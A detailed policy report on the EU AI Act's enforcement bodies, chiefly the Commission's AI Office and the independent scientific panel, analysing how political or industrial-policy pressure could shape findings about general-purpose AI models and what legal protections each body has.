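# The EU AI Office, the AI Act's scientific panel and their independence from the European Commission

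## The AI Office, the scientific panel and the meaning of independence

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, in force since 1 August 2024. One chapter covers general-purpose AI models (GPAI models), which can perform a wide range of tasks and be built into other companies' products. Examples include the large language models behind today's chatbots. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces that chapter against the companies that make the models. It does this through its AI Office, which is part of the Commission. A scientific panel of 60 outside experts has advised the Office since June 2026.

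Under EU law, the Commission decides whether an AI model is dangerous. It is harder to determine who can suppress such a finding. The Commission also runs an industrial policy and wants European firms to build and use more AI, so it may have reasons to prefer some findings over others. An official can suppress an unwelcome finding by ordering someone to change it, but there are also less visible ways, most of which leave no record of an order.

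### What the Act asks of model providers

Article 53 of the Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires every provider that puts a GPAI model on the EU market to keep technical documentation ready for the AI Office. The provider must also give businesses that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. Providers from outside the EU need a representative inside it, according to the Commission's *General FAQ* on these models. Providers of open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties, but not from the copyright policy or the summary. The Commission considers a firm that fine-tunes somebody else's model a provider only if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the original training compute.

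The Act's closest category to a "dangerous model" is the general-purpose AI model with systemic risk. Systemic risk is a risk specific to the most capable models that could have a significant impact across the Union, through the models' reach or through harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Under Article 55, providers of such models must also evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave). They must assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay, and protect the model and its hardware against cyberattack. These duties apply to open-source models too.

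Under Article 51, a model can enter this class in two ways. It can have "high impact capabilities", which the law presumes once training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The Commission's guidelines use a hundredth of that, 10^23 operations, as a rough threshold for counting as a GPAI model at all, which is about the compute needed to train a model with one billion parameters. The Commission can also designate a model that has equivalent capabilities or impact, either on its own initiative or after a qualified alert, which is a reasoned warning from the scientific panel.

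The Commission can use its judgement to exempt a model that crosses the 10^25 threshold from the extra duties. A provider whose model crosses the threshold, or will cross it, must notify the Commission within two weeks, and may argue in the notification that the model does not match the most advanced ones. If the Commission accepts the argument, the extra duties stop applying when it informs the provider. If it rejects the argument, they apply from the moment the model crossed the threshold. The Commission can also change the threshold by delegated act (secondary legislation that it adopts under powers in the Act).

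Providers have some choice in how they meet the duties. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets out specific measures, and a provider that signs and follows it can use it to demonstrate compliance until a European harmonised standard exists. Signing is voluntary, but a provider that does not sign must still meet the duties and show the Commission that its own methods are adequate.

The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. The AI Office promised that, for the first year, it would treat signatories of the Code who had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith. The Commission's enforcement powers, including fines, began on 2 August 2026. Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

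Under Article 101, the Commission may fine a GPAI provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the limit for companies with a turnover above €500 million. Grounds for a fine include intentionally or negligently breaching the rules, giving a misleading answer to a request for information, and refusing to open a model for evaluation. The Act's higher ceiling of 7% or €35 million applies to breaches of its ban on practices such as social scoring, though some press reports wrongly give 7% as the ceiling for GPAI providers. *EU AI Act Enforcement*, from the compliance site Sorena, correctly distinguishes the two ceilings. The Court of Justice of the European Union can cancel, reduce or increase a fine.

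The Commission can act faster through interim measures than through fines. Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755, which sets out the procedural rules it adopted on 20 July 2026, allows it to order such measures before opening proceedings. It can keep a model off the market if the matter is urgent and an infringement appears likely on first examination.

### Four bodies, one of which decides

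The AI Office evaluates models, requests information and measures from providers, and prepares the Commission's use of sanctions. In law, a reference to the Office is a reference to the Commission. The European Commission's web page for the Office lists promoting "an innovative ecosystem of trustworthy AI" as a second mission alongside enforcement.

The scientific panel advises the Office and national authorities on which models carry systemic risk and how to test them, and it may send the Office a qualified alert. The Commission announced the panel's appointment on 1 June 2026 in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026), ten months after the duties on new models began to apply and two months before it could enforce them. Members serve in a personal capacity for renewable 24-month terms, and the Commission says most of them work in academia.

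The AI Board consists of one representative per Member State. It advises the Commission and helps national authorities apply the Act consistently, and it gave feedback on the Commission's guidelines for GPAI models. The Board cannot open or close a case against a GPAI provider.

The Advisory Forum gives the Commission and the Board the views of stakeholders from companies (including start-ups), civil society and academia. Its permanent members include the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, the cybersecurity agency ENISA and the standardisation bodies. The forum covers the whole Act, while the scientific panel focuses on GPAI models.

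So the power to bind a provider sits in one place. The other three bodies can inform the Commission, and perhaps embarrass it.

### Two kinds of independence, and independence from whom

Formal independence is legal protection from instruction, dismissal and budget control. Anyone can check for it by reading the statute. Practical independence is the extent to which a body reaches and publishes its own conclusions, whatever its legal status. It shows only in the body's conduct, mainly when a conclusion is unwelcome to someone with power over it. If a regulator has always agreed with its political superiors, its record is not enough to tell whether it is obedient or is independent and shares their views.

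A body's formal independence often differs from its independence in practice. The AI Office has no formal independence from the Commission, since it belongs to one of the Commission's departments, but officials inside a ministry can still write an honest assessment and get it published. Legal protection does not guarantee independence in practice either. The intelligence historian Warner (2019) records in *Politicization and Advantage* that the US Congress amended the National Security Act in 1992 to require that intelligence analysis be "independent of political considerations". A decade later, there was a bitter dispute over what the agencies had said about Iraqi weapons. Curlee (2026), in *What They Want to Hear*, describes a current campaign of firings and security-clearance revocations against US intelligence staff, even though analytic standards, layered review and ombudsmen protect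 their work on paper.

The word "independent" is also ambiguous about whom a body is independent from. When EU texts call an expert independent, they tend to mean independent of industry. Under the Implementing Regulation of July 2026, for example, before the Commission appoints an outside expert to evaluate a model, it must consider whether the expert shares ownership, management, staff or resources with a provider, and whether the two have had a contract within at least the past 12 months. It must also consider the expert's earlier evaluation work for the Commission, but again as evidence of the expert's independence from providers. These checks are a sensible protection against capture by companies, but an expert could pass them all and still depend on the Commission to appoint them, set the question and decide whether to publish.

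### What politicisation means

Scholars of intelligence agencies have thought longer than most about experts who assess dangers for a government that already has a policy. They call the characteristic failure politicisation. The standard book on it is Joshua Rovner's *Fixing the Facts* (2015). In an interview about the book, SMU's *Joshua Rovner on Iraq and the Politics of Intelligence*, Rovner defines politicisation as "the manipulation of intelligence to reflect policy preferences". He excludes ordinary contact between analysts and policymakers, because analysts who never meet policymakers are of no use to them, and the term would be meaningless if it covered every meeting.

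Rovner's (2008) doctoral thesis, *Intelligence-Policy Relations and the Problem of Politicization*, separates two forms of politicisation. Direct politicisation occurs when leaders intervene to change specific conclusions, rewarding compliant analysts and threatening the rest. Indirect politicisation occurs when leaders tacitly signal the direction in which they would like estimates to go, and analysts adjust without being ordered to. The thesis distinguishes politicisation from two other failures: neglect, in which leaders ignore the analysis or pick out the parts they like, and excessive harmony, in which leaders and analysts are unwilling to challenge each other.

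Rovner argues that leaders bend assessments they are free to ignore because those assessments are valuable in public. Leaders who have committed to a controversial policy need someone credible to vouch for it, and an agency with access to secrets is more persuasive than any minister. The AI Office is in a comparable position. It can demand access to source code and model weights (the numbers that a model learns in training), which few outsiders see, so its word that a model is safe would be hard to contradict. The comparison is imperfect because a finding of systemic risk imposes duties on a company, while an intelligence estimate has no legal effect, but if anything this difference strengthens the motive to intervene before a finding is made.

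There are many steps between a blunt order and a tacit signal. Bollfrass's *How does intelligence become politicized?* describes a scale devised by the political scientist Glenn Hastedt. It runs from leaders overruling analysts and imposing a conclusion to leaders altering the assumptions behind an analysis, its decision rules, or the institutional setting in which it is discussed. The blunt methods are easy to detect, while the subtle ones work best when the evidence supports more than one reading, as it does for most questions about what a new AI model might do.

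Analysts' own policy preferences can also distort their work. Warner recounts how, from 1965 to 1970, CIA economists maintained that Cambodia would not let North Vietnam ship arms through the port of Sihanoukville, despite mounting evidence to the contrary. An internal history later found that some of them had been determined not to give the Pentagon an excuse to widen the war. AI experts have policy preferences too, some for stricter regulation and some against it. Warner also notes that politicians accuse analysts of politicisation in order to win policy arguments. Such an accusation against the AI Office or the panel is therefore weak evidence unless it is backed by specifics.

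Rovner (2017), in *Intelligence, Politicization, and the Russia Probe*, suggests some signs that would be better evidence of politicization, though he warns that episodes are extremely hard to classify. An official may temper an earlier statement although the underlying information hasn't changed, an agency may depart from its usual procedures, or insiders may give specific accounts of interference where before there were only vague complaints. He expects trouble when the political stakes are very high and leaders have taken public positions that the experts' judgements contradict.

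It also helps to distinguish findings from decisions. Betts (2025), in *The Intelligence Community's Politicization*, calls it a "sacred norm" that political opinion should stay out of the analysis of facts. No such norm covers decisions about how to respond to those facts. The Commission would be making the kind of political judgement that executives exist to make if it accepted that a model can help an amateur mount a cyberattack but decided that a fine would be disproportionate. It would be politicising the finding if it had the sentence about cyberattacks softened to make the fine look unnecessary.

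The definition of politicisation has to be slightly wider for a regulator than Rovner's. Here it means bending an expert assessment, or its timing, scope or use, to suit a policy already chosen. This includes part of what he calls neglect, because a regulator can defeat a sound assessment by not acting on it.

### Six points at which influence can enter

Someone could distort the work of the AI Office or the scientific panel at six points: appointment, agenda, resources, timing, publication and follow-up. Most of these come directly from the intelligence literature. Resources and timing matter more for a body that has to test products and bring cases.

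Appointment comes first because whoever picks the experts can choose people likely to agree, and may never need to discuss a finding with them. Rovner calls this "manipulation by appointment" and notes that it is attractive because appointing reliable friends seldom causes a scandal, whereas putting pressure on senior officials can. Critics accused President Reagan of it when he put his campaign manager, William Casey, in charge of US intelligence. Dismissal and renewal belong in the same category as appointment. The Commission appointed every member of the panel, and their first terms end in 2028.

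The agenda, meaning which models a body examines, what it asks about them and what standard it applies, is at the subtle end of Hastedt's scale. The compute threshold is the clearest example. Under Recital 111 of the Act, the threshold is expected to change as algorithms and hardware improve, after consultation with scientists, industry and civil society. Raising it might be scientifically justified, but it might also release a group of models from the systemic-risk duties without anyone having disputed a finding about them. Outsiders would find it hard to tell the two cases apart.

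A shortage of testers limits what the AI Office can discover, whether or not anybody intended it to. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's Executive Vice-President for technological sovereignty, told a member of the European Parliament that the Office had more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reports that recruitment takes months and that candidates take other jobs while they wait. Staff must also be EU citizens, and the Office's British counterpart has been able to pay above normal civil service rates. None of this is necessarily politicisation, since the citizenship rule applies across the Commission.

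A correct finding can lose its effect if it is released at the wrong time. A warning about a model is less useful once millions of people use the model, or once the legislature has voted on the rules in question. The Commission chooses when to open proceedings. Releasing a finding early can serve a policy just as delaying it can, without any change to the conclusion. In 2007 President George W. Bush disliked an intelligence estimate on Iran's nuclear programme and worried that it would leak. By Warner's account, he ordered its declassification himself to give his administration a head start on containing the diplomatic damage.

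Published expert findings can be quoted selectively, and secrecy makes this problem worse. In 1969 Senator J. William Fulbright complained that the head of the CIA had told him one thing about Soviet missiles in closed session while the defence secretary was saying another in public. The secretary could not rebut Fulbright without declassifying the estimate, and voters could not judge who was right. Members of the scientific panel sign a declaration of confidentiality, and even a provider under investigation has no right of access to the panel's internal documents in the Commission's file. There are decent reasons for this, including protecting trade secrets and allowing candid discussion, but it makes it hard for outsiders to compare the experts' conclusions with the Commission's actions.

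The last point is follow-up, where the experts' work can come to nothing without anyone interfering with them. They can promptly reach and publish an unwelcome conclusion, and the Commission can still take no action. Designation remains the Commission's decision even after a qualified alert, since legislators were understandably unwilling to let 60 part-time advisers impose duties that carry fines. A decision not to act may be sound, and the Commission's reasons, if it gives any, are the way to distinguish it from neglect.

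## The AI Office as a department of the Commission

Lawyers and journalists often write about the AI Office as if it were a regulator in its own right. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, for instance, says that the Office sent model providers their first formal requests for information on 29 August 2026, but later explains that the power to send those requests belongs to the Commission. The distinction matters when the Office's staff and the Commission's leaders disagree about a model, because only the leaders' view has legal effect.

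### No powers of its own

Article 3(47) of the AI Act, which Springlex's *Article 64 AI Office* reproduces, defines the Office as the Commission's "function" of contributing to the implementation, monitoring and supervision of AI systems and GPAI models. A function has no legal personality, so the Office cannot own property, sign contracts or go to court in its own name. A company that wants to challenge the Office's actions in court must sue the Commission.

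Other provisions fit this definition. Article 64 originally had two short paragraphs, still shown on the European Commission's *Article 64* page. Under the first, the Commission develops the EU's AI expertise "through the AI Office", and under the second, Member States must facilitate the Office's tasks. Article 88 gives the Commission exclusive power to supervise and enforce the rules on GPAI models. It requires the Commission to entrust this work to the Office, without limiting the Commission's power to organise itself. Under Article 101, in the European Commission's consolidated text, the Commission also sends the provider its preliminary findings, hears the reply, establishes the infringement and sets the fine.

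The European Commission created the Office through its *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024), which took effect that February, before the AI Act was law. Article 1 makes the Office part of the Directorate-General for Communications Networks, Content and Technology (DG CNECT), the Commission's department for digital policy. According to the recitals, the Office is subject to that department's annual management plan and follows the Commission's internal processes. The recitals also allow the Commission to revise the Decision once the Act is in place. The Commission could therefore reorganise the Office or move it to another department without a vote in the European Parliament, but it could not simply abolish the Office, because the Act assigns it tasks.

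While the Commission was drafting the Decision, it was unclear how much freedom the Office would get. Digital Watch's *European Commission to establish European AI Office for EU AI Act enforcement* describes a leaked draft that gave the Office a separate budget line. It was still under discussion whether the Office would have its own political objectives or work as an extension of the unit responsible for the AI Act. In early 2024, the law firm Baker McKenzie also listed this question as unanswered. The final Decision comes close to making the Office an extension of that unit, and its article on financing contains no separate budget line.

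According to a footnote to the Decision, the AI Office is not a "European Office" in the sense of the EU's Financial Regulation. The anti-fraud office OLAF is also part of the Commission, but EU legislation forbids its director-general to take instructions from anyone, including the Commission, about investigations. The director-general can also take the Commission to court over a measure that threatens this independence. The Parliament and the Member States could have given the AI Office similar protection without moving it out of the Commission, but did not.

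The legal wording became more confusing in July 2026, when the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act. Under its new Articles 75 to 75d, which concern certain AI systems as distinct from the models underneath them, "the AI Office" opens investigations, adopts decisions and imposes fines. Read together with Article 3(47), these articles give the Commission more power and the Office more work, although their wording can suggest that the Office has powers of its own. Recital 32 describes part of the same competence as a grant of powers to the Commission, and a testing body that assesses a system for the Office acts "on behalf of the Commission".

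### How a conclusion travels upwards

Suppose engineers in the Office's AI Safety unit have tested a new model and concluded that the Commission should restrict it in the EU until the provider adds stronger safeguards. Article 93 of the Act allows the Commission to request this, and Article 101 allows it to fine a provider that does not comply. Together, the Act and the Commission's Rules of Procedure show how the engineers' conclusion could become a binding decision, though custom fills some of the gaps.

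Managers can influence the Office's conclusions about a model before it is tested. The Office usually starts with a request for information. If the answers are insufficient, it can evaluate the model under Article 92, according to Mondaq. Evaluations take staff and computing time, which managers have to allocate. A manager who would rather not know the result can give the test low priority, and may also have a good reason for doing so.

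Once the engineers have results, the Office has to turn them into a draft decision with legal reasons. The 2024 Decision calls this "assisting in the preparation of decisions of the Commission". Lawyers in the Office would do much of the drafting. The draft would then go to the heads of unit, then to the Office's director, and then to the director-general of DG CNECT, each of whom can ask for more evidence or soften a sentence. Much of this is ordinary quality control, since a decision should not include claims that would fail in court. But the text alone may not show whether an edit was made out of legal caution or to please a Commissioner.

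The Office may also hold what the Act calls a structured dialogue with the provider before the Commission requests any measure. If the provider offers commitments that address the risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. This may well be the best outcome, because it is quick and avoids years of litigation. But it also gives the Commission a respectable way to replace the restriction the engineers recommended with something milder. In *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026), a Commission official says that the Office intends to maintain a "constructive dialogue" with providers.

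The draft then needs the support of the responsible Commissioner, currently Henna Virkkunen, and her cabinet (her private office of political advisers). By custom, a department consults the rest of the Commission on a sensitive file only after the Commissioner agrees. A conclusion can be dropped with less notice at this stage than at any later one, because few people outside DG CNECT have seen it.

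If Virkkunen agrees, DG CNECT opens an inter-service consultation, sending the draft to other departments for their opinion. It must consult the Legal Service and every department with a legitimate interest. For a restriction on a leading model, these would probably include the departments for industry, trade, justice and home affairs, and the Secretariat-General, which works for the Commission's President. Those consulted can agree, propose changes or object. An objection delays the draft but does not block it, and usually sends the dispute to the Commissioners' cabinets.

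The trade department would have a practical reason to take an interest. Shortly before the new enforcement powers began, the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large online platforms. Soares reports that President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price". Most of the leading models come from American companies, and the officials consulted would know that an order against one of these companies could bring a similar response.

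The provider also has a right to comment. Its comments can justifiably change the conclusion, since the company knows its model better than anyone and may show that the engineers made a mistake. Commenting also takes time, and the model stays on sale in the meantime unless the Commission uses interim measures.

The last stage is the College, the 27 Commissioners acting together. They can adopt a decision at a meeting, by majority vote if necessary, or by written procedure, in which a draft passes unless a Commissioner objects or asks for a discussion before a deadline. For management and administrative measures, the College can empower a single Commissioner to act in its name or delegate the task to a director-general. The AI Act does not specify which route applies to which measure. A routine request for information could plausibly be delegated, but it is hard to imagine the Commission restricting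 a leading American model without the full College. Whichever route is used, the decision is the Commission's. When Thierry Breton, then a Commissioner, signed the Decision that created the Office, he did so "For the Commission".

Commissioners are entitled to reject the draft for reasons unrelated to the model, such as a trade negotiation, and they do not have to publish the engineers' finding. A provider can challenge a restriction before the Court of Justice, but the court cannot review a draft that never left the Commissioner's cabinet. Under the Omnibus, national authorities have slightly more leverage than the Office's own engineers, who have no deadline they can invoke. If a national authority asks the Office to look into an AI system within the Office's competence, the Office must reply within four months and give reasons if it will not act.

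A long chain of approval does not prove that decisions are politicised. The Commission decides competition cases in much the same way, and the Google fine is evidence that it can reach a conclusion that the American government hates. The fine is weaker evidence of how the Commission would decide a case in which its own industrial policy favours leniency.

### The Office as it is now

In May 2024, Table.Media's *AI Office* reported that the Commission was converting an existing part of DG CNECT, Department A, into the Office, with Lucilla Sioli as its head and Kilian Gross in charge of its most important unit. *EU AI Office*, an analysis by the civil society organisation CAIDP Europe, called the result "a slight adaptation" of the old directorate for AI and digital industry. CAIDP Europe welcomed the Office but regretted the "opacity" around its creation. It wanted a real consultation on what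 each unit would do, and asked what part the Commission's justice department, which is responsible for fundamental rights and data protection, would play.

The 2024 Decision partly answers the last question, since it requires the Office to work with other departments, but it does not name the justice department. Margrethe Vestager, then a Commissioner, defended the new Office by saying that it would help to ensure "a coherent implementation" of the Act, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU's AI office to employ more than 140*. Her defence does not address CAIDP Europe's complaint about openness.

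The Office has six units, according to the European Commission's *European AI Office*. Two of them, Regulation and Compliance and AI Safety, do most of the work on the AI Act. The other four are Excellence in AI and Robotics, AI Innovation and Policy Coordination, AI for Societal Good, and AI in Health and Life Science. In addition to the units, the Office has a Lead Scientific Adviser and an adviser for international affairs.

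Published staff numbers differ, partly because they count different things. In May 2026, the Commission's web page still gave a total of more than 125, while the newer count in Agence Europe was more than 140. The Commission had planned for that many people in May 2024, so the Office took about two years to reach its intended size. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* gives a combined total of 71 people for the two units that enforce the Act at the start of August 2026, about half of the Office. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the evaluation unit had 36, slightly fewer than Virkkunen's figure for AI Safety.

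AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) describes 38 additional staff as part of a new team to monitor AI companies. Politis describes about 40 new contract posts, which the Commission expects to become available during 2027. These are probably the same posts, in which case many of the new staff had not arrived when the enforcement powers began. They would bring the two units to about 110 people. Transformer reports that Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, had argued that the units needed at least 200.

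The type of contract also matters. Recital 29 of the Omnibus calls for "a sufficient number of permanent personnel" with technical expertise, but the posts the Commission has advertised are for contract staff. An engineer who hopes for a renewal has more reason than a permanent official to avoid annoying a superior. But contract posts may be easier to fill with people from AI companies who do not want a career in Brussels.

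Figures for the budget are scarcer and older. In autumn 2025 Transformer put the Office's budget at €46.5 million, citing the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, and compared it with the £100 million that the UK's AI Security Institute started with. The comparison is rough because the British institute does not enforce a law and the EU figure also covers other tasks.

The Office also depends on DG CNECT for its resources. Under Article 8 of the 2024 Decision, its officials are staff whom the department already employs or redeploys. Money for other staff and for operations comes from the Digital Europe Programme, an EU funding programme for digital technology that runs until the end of 2027. The operational money comes from the programme's objective for artificial intelligence, so testing models competes for funds with spreading the use of AI, and officials in the same department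 help to decide between them.

Since July 2026, Article 64 has had a third paragraph, which provides that the Office is to have adequate resources for enforcement. The Office's managers can cite it in budget talks, but it is "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure", so it doesn't oblige anyone to approve the money.

The Commission took a long time to find a Lead Scientific Adviser, who is supposed to guide the Office's scientific approach to GPAI models. Applications closed in December 2024. *EU Commission still lacking lead scientific advisor on AI* (Kroet, 2025) reported that the post was still empty in May 2025, even though the Commission had received dozens of applications. It was still empty that autumn, after the duties on providers of new models had begun to apply.

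In the meantime, some outsiders worried that the Commission would promote one of its own officials. Petropoulos and Reddel, in *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces*, argued that an internal candidate was unlikely to have the necessary credentials, and that the adviser would strongly influence whom the Office hired and how it worked. Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* reports that the Commission instead appointed Alessandro Abate, a professor of computer science at the University of Oxford. An outside academic with a reputation to protect is probably harder to pressure than a career official. But he advises from inside the Office's hierarchy, and the AI Act gives him no right to publish a dissent.

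### Promoting AI and policing it

Article 2 of the 2024 Decision first gives the Office the task of implementing and enforcing the AI Act. The second task is to support the "accelerated development, roll-out and use" of trustworthy AI and contribute to the EU's competitiveness and economic growth. For this second task, the Office helps to run policies such as the AI Continent Action Plan of April 2025 and the Apply AI Strategy of October 2025, which is meant to get more European firms to use AI. At the political level, Virkkunen is responsible for both tasks. The ECA Journal (2026), the magazine of the EU's Court of Auditors, headlined its interview with her "I want this continent to become an AI Continent".

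These tasks could conflict. Many businesses build their products on a handful of GPAI models, so a restriction on one model would hurt both its provider and the firms that the Office's other units are encouraging to adopt AI. The EU wants at least 75% of its companies to use AI, cloud computing or big data by 2030, and the recitals to the 2024 Decision mention faster progress towards such targets as a reason for new action. The adoption figures would reflect the effect of a restriction, but no statistic would capture a cyberattack that it prevented. An official who is responsible for both tasks therefore has an ongoing incentive to give slightly too little weight to evidence that a model is dangerous.

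The conflict would be sharpest with a European provider. Mistral, a French developer that has signed the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, is the kind of company the industrial policy is meant to produce. If the Office's engineers found a serious fault in one of Mistral's models, the Office would have to recommend action against a success of its own policy.

There is also a reasonable case for keeping the two tasks together. People who regularly work with developers and start-ups learn how companies train and deploy models, what they can realistically document and which safeguards they tend to skip. Harry Law, a Cambridge researcher who used to work at DeepMind, told Transformer that designing good rules takes people who understand the details of training and deployment. He was talking about technical recruitment, not promotion, but an office that does both tasks may attract such people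 more easily. The 2024 Decision also has the Office cooperate with EuroHPC, the EU's supercomputing body, whose expertise could help with testing. A regulator that never hears what its rules cost companies may also impose requirements that achieve little.

On balance, the argument from knowledge supports contact between the two sides more than it supports a shared chain of command. An engineer in the AI Safety unit can ask a colleague in the innovation unit how start-ups use a model even if they report to different directors. The conflict between the two jobs is mild among the engineers, who mostly do only one of them, and grows as a draft moves up to people who must answer for both. Splitting the Office in two inside DG CNECT would not remove the conflict, because both halves would still report to the same director-general and Commissioner.

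### Independent of governments but not of Commissioners

The Commission usually answers doubts about its independence by citing the Treaty on European Union. Article 17(3) requires the Commission to be completely independent and forbids Commissioners to seek or take instructions from any government or other institution. This guarantee matters for AI enforcement. If the French government asked Virkkunen to be lenient with Mistral, or the US government asked the same for an American company, the Treaty would require her to ignore the request.

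The Treaty protects the Commission only from outsiders. Because the Office is part of the Commission, the Treaty does not protect its staff from Virkkunen, from the other Commissioners or from the President, who decides how the Commission organises itself and can require a Commissioner to resign. The EU's Staff Regulations also forbid officials to take instructions from anyone outside their institution, but not from people inside it.

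Article 21a of the Staff Regulations gives officials some protection. An official who considers an order irregular, or likely to cause serious difficulties, can object in writing and take the matter to the next level up. If that superior confirms the order in writing, the official must carry it out unless it is manifestly illegal or breaches safety standards. An engineer whose director told her to delete a finding could therefore force her superiors to put the instruction in writing, but not to keep the finding. The rule is also of little use against tacit signals, because it applies only to orders.

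The AI Act is stricter with the Member States than with the Commission. Article 70 requires national authorities to exercise their powers "independently, impartially and without bias", and it obliges Member States to give them adequate money, staff and equipment. The Omnibus added a similar provision on resources for the AI Office, but the Office still has no equivalent duty of independence. One explanation is that legislators thought the Treaty already required the Commission to be independent. Another is that the Commission proposed the Act, and institutions rarely propose limits on their own leaders.

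Article 70's wording is weaker than the "complete independence" that EU law requires of data protection authorities, and it does not clearly stop a government from placing its AI authority inside a ministry. But a national official under pressure from a minister can invoke it, and an official in the AI Office has no equivalent provision.

The difference matters in practice because the Omnibus makes the Office exclusively competent for AI systems that form part of very large online platforms and search engines. A national authority supervising such a system would have had to act independently under Article 70. A lawyer might argue that this duty passes to the Office along with the work, since recital 33 gives the Office "the same role and responsibility" as a national market surveillance authority. This is arguable, but Article 70 applies to authorities that Member States establish or designate,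 and the Commission is not one of them. Companies can still rely on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which entitles everyone to impartial treatment by the EU institutions. That right helps a provider who thinks the Commission has treated it unfairly, but is much less useful to an engineer who thinks the Commission has been too lenient with the provider.

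## How the scientific panel is chosen, run and kept free of interests

Under Article 68(4) of the AI Act, as reproduced on the website artificialintelligenceact.eu, members of the scientific panel must "neither seek nor take instructions from anyone", including the Commission, when they carry out the panel's tasks. These tasks include warning the AI Office about systemic risks. An AI Office official, by contrast, must usually obey a written order to drop a finding.

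Panel members therefore have a formal protection that the Office's own staff lack. It covers their conclusions, but not who joins the panel, who works on which question, who gets paid or what the public can read. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets the rules on those matters and leaves most of the decisions to the European Commission.

### Appointment, renewal and removal

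The Commission chooses the panel's members. After consulting the AI Board, it decides how many experts to appoint, up to 60, then publishes a call with selection criteria and picks from the applicants. The panel has no vote on its own membership, and the regulation gives the European Parliament no role in the selection. Qualified applicants who are not appointed go on a reserve list, from which the Commission can replace a member it has dismissed.

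The Commission can renew the two-year terms any number of times, and the regulation does not require it to explain a refusal. Members who want to stay therefore have some reason to remain on good terms with the Commission. The pressure is probably mild for most, because a professor who loses a part-time advisory post still has a salary. It may be stronger for a young researcher who would like to work for the Office.

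Dismissing a panel member requires a reason, unlike declining to renew their term, and disagreeing with the Commission is not a valid one. The Commission may dismiss members who no longer meet the conditions on independence or who break the confidentiality rules. The AI Office may also dismiss members who breach the independence rules, so it can remove people who write the warnings it receives.

The European Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025) adds a vaguer ground for dismissal, allowing the Commission to remove members who are "no longer capable of contributing effectively to the group's deliberations". A member dismissed on that ground alone could argue in court that a call for applications cannot add to the grounds in a regulation. The panel has no vote on dismissals, and the regulation contains no appeal procedure.

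### Who runs the work

The members recommend a chair and a vice-chair by simple majority, and the Commission appoints them. The regulation does not say that the Commission must follow the recommendation. In 2026 the members nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair, according to the European Commission.

The AI Office and the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, provide the panel's secretariat. The secretariat processes requests from national authorities, manages members' conflicts of interest and checks that members follow the rules of procedure. The panel votes on those rules, but only the secretariat can propose them, and it must also agree to the result. If members wanted a right to publish dissenting opinions, for example, the secretariat could decline to propose one.

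The Commission also picks the panel members for each task, after consulting the chair. It may name a rapporteur, who leads the work, and two contributors. It considers expertise, availability, possible conflicts of interest and security concerns. These criteria are sensible but loose enough for an official to choose someone whose views he already knows. Where scientists disagree, as they do about how much a model could help a novice build a weapon, the choice of rapporteur may do much to determine the panel's conclusion.

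Members can defend against this by deciding at any time to prepare a qualified alert, or to take up another of the panel's tasks, without a request from the Commission. A simple majority of the panel can then issue the alert. Members also have some say in the ordinary agenda. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reports that the Office presented its priorities at the November 2026 meeting and invited members to suggest topics.

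The rules on pay weaken this right of initiative. Rapporteurs and contributors receive a fee only for tasks that the AI Office has requested, so an expert who spends three weeks documenting a danger that the Office has not asked about receives only travel expenses. The reason may be budgetary, since the Commission can hardly promise to pay for unlimited work that it did not order. But the rule still steers busy people towards the Office's questions. It also favours members whose employers let them prepare alerts during working hours, and these employers are likely to be organisations with strong views about AI risk.

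The panel can gather evidence from outsiders at hearings. If three members request one, the chair may ask the secretariat to organise it. National authorities that want the panel's help must go through the Office, which decides within two weeks whether the request is necessary and proportionate. The Office must give reasons if it refuses, but the panel has no say in whether to accept the work.

### What the public gets to see

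The secretariat must publish the members' names, CVs and declarations of interests, the rules of procedure, and the panel's opinions and recommendations. It may withhold an opinion if publishing it would disclose confidential business information, trade secrets or "strategic interests of the Union".

The last exception is worrying because the regulation does not define it and Commission staff apply it. If the panel concluded that a European company's best model was unsafe, someone could claim that publishing the conclusion would harm a strategic interest. The call is more reassuring because it allows exceptions only where disclosure would undermine an interest protected by the EU's general law on access to documents. A journalist could request the opinion under that law and challenge a refusal in court, though this would take time.

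The regulation does not list qualified alerts among the documents that the secretariat must publish. An alert might count as an "opinion", but the text is unclear. Members cannot easily make alerts public themselves, because they may not disclose confidential information they learn through their work on the panel.

The Commission knew about this gap before it adopted the regulation. In November 2024 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, commented on a draft. Its *EU Scientific Panel Feedback* (2024) proposed publishing alerts without naming the model or its provider, and changing the panel's composition, voting and working methods. *AI model providers see EU Commission finalize panel of scientific experts* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that the final act differed significantly from the earlier draft on conflicts of interest, internal procedures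 and transparency. The table compares the institute's main requests with the final text.

| Request by the Future of Life Institute | Final regulation |
|---|---|
| Let a simple majority issue an alert, instead of a qualified majority | Yes |
| Appoint at least one national per participating country | Yes, with exceptions |
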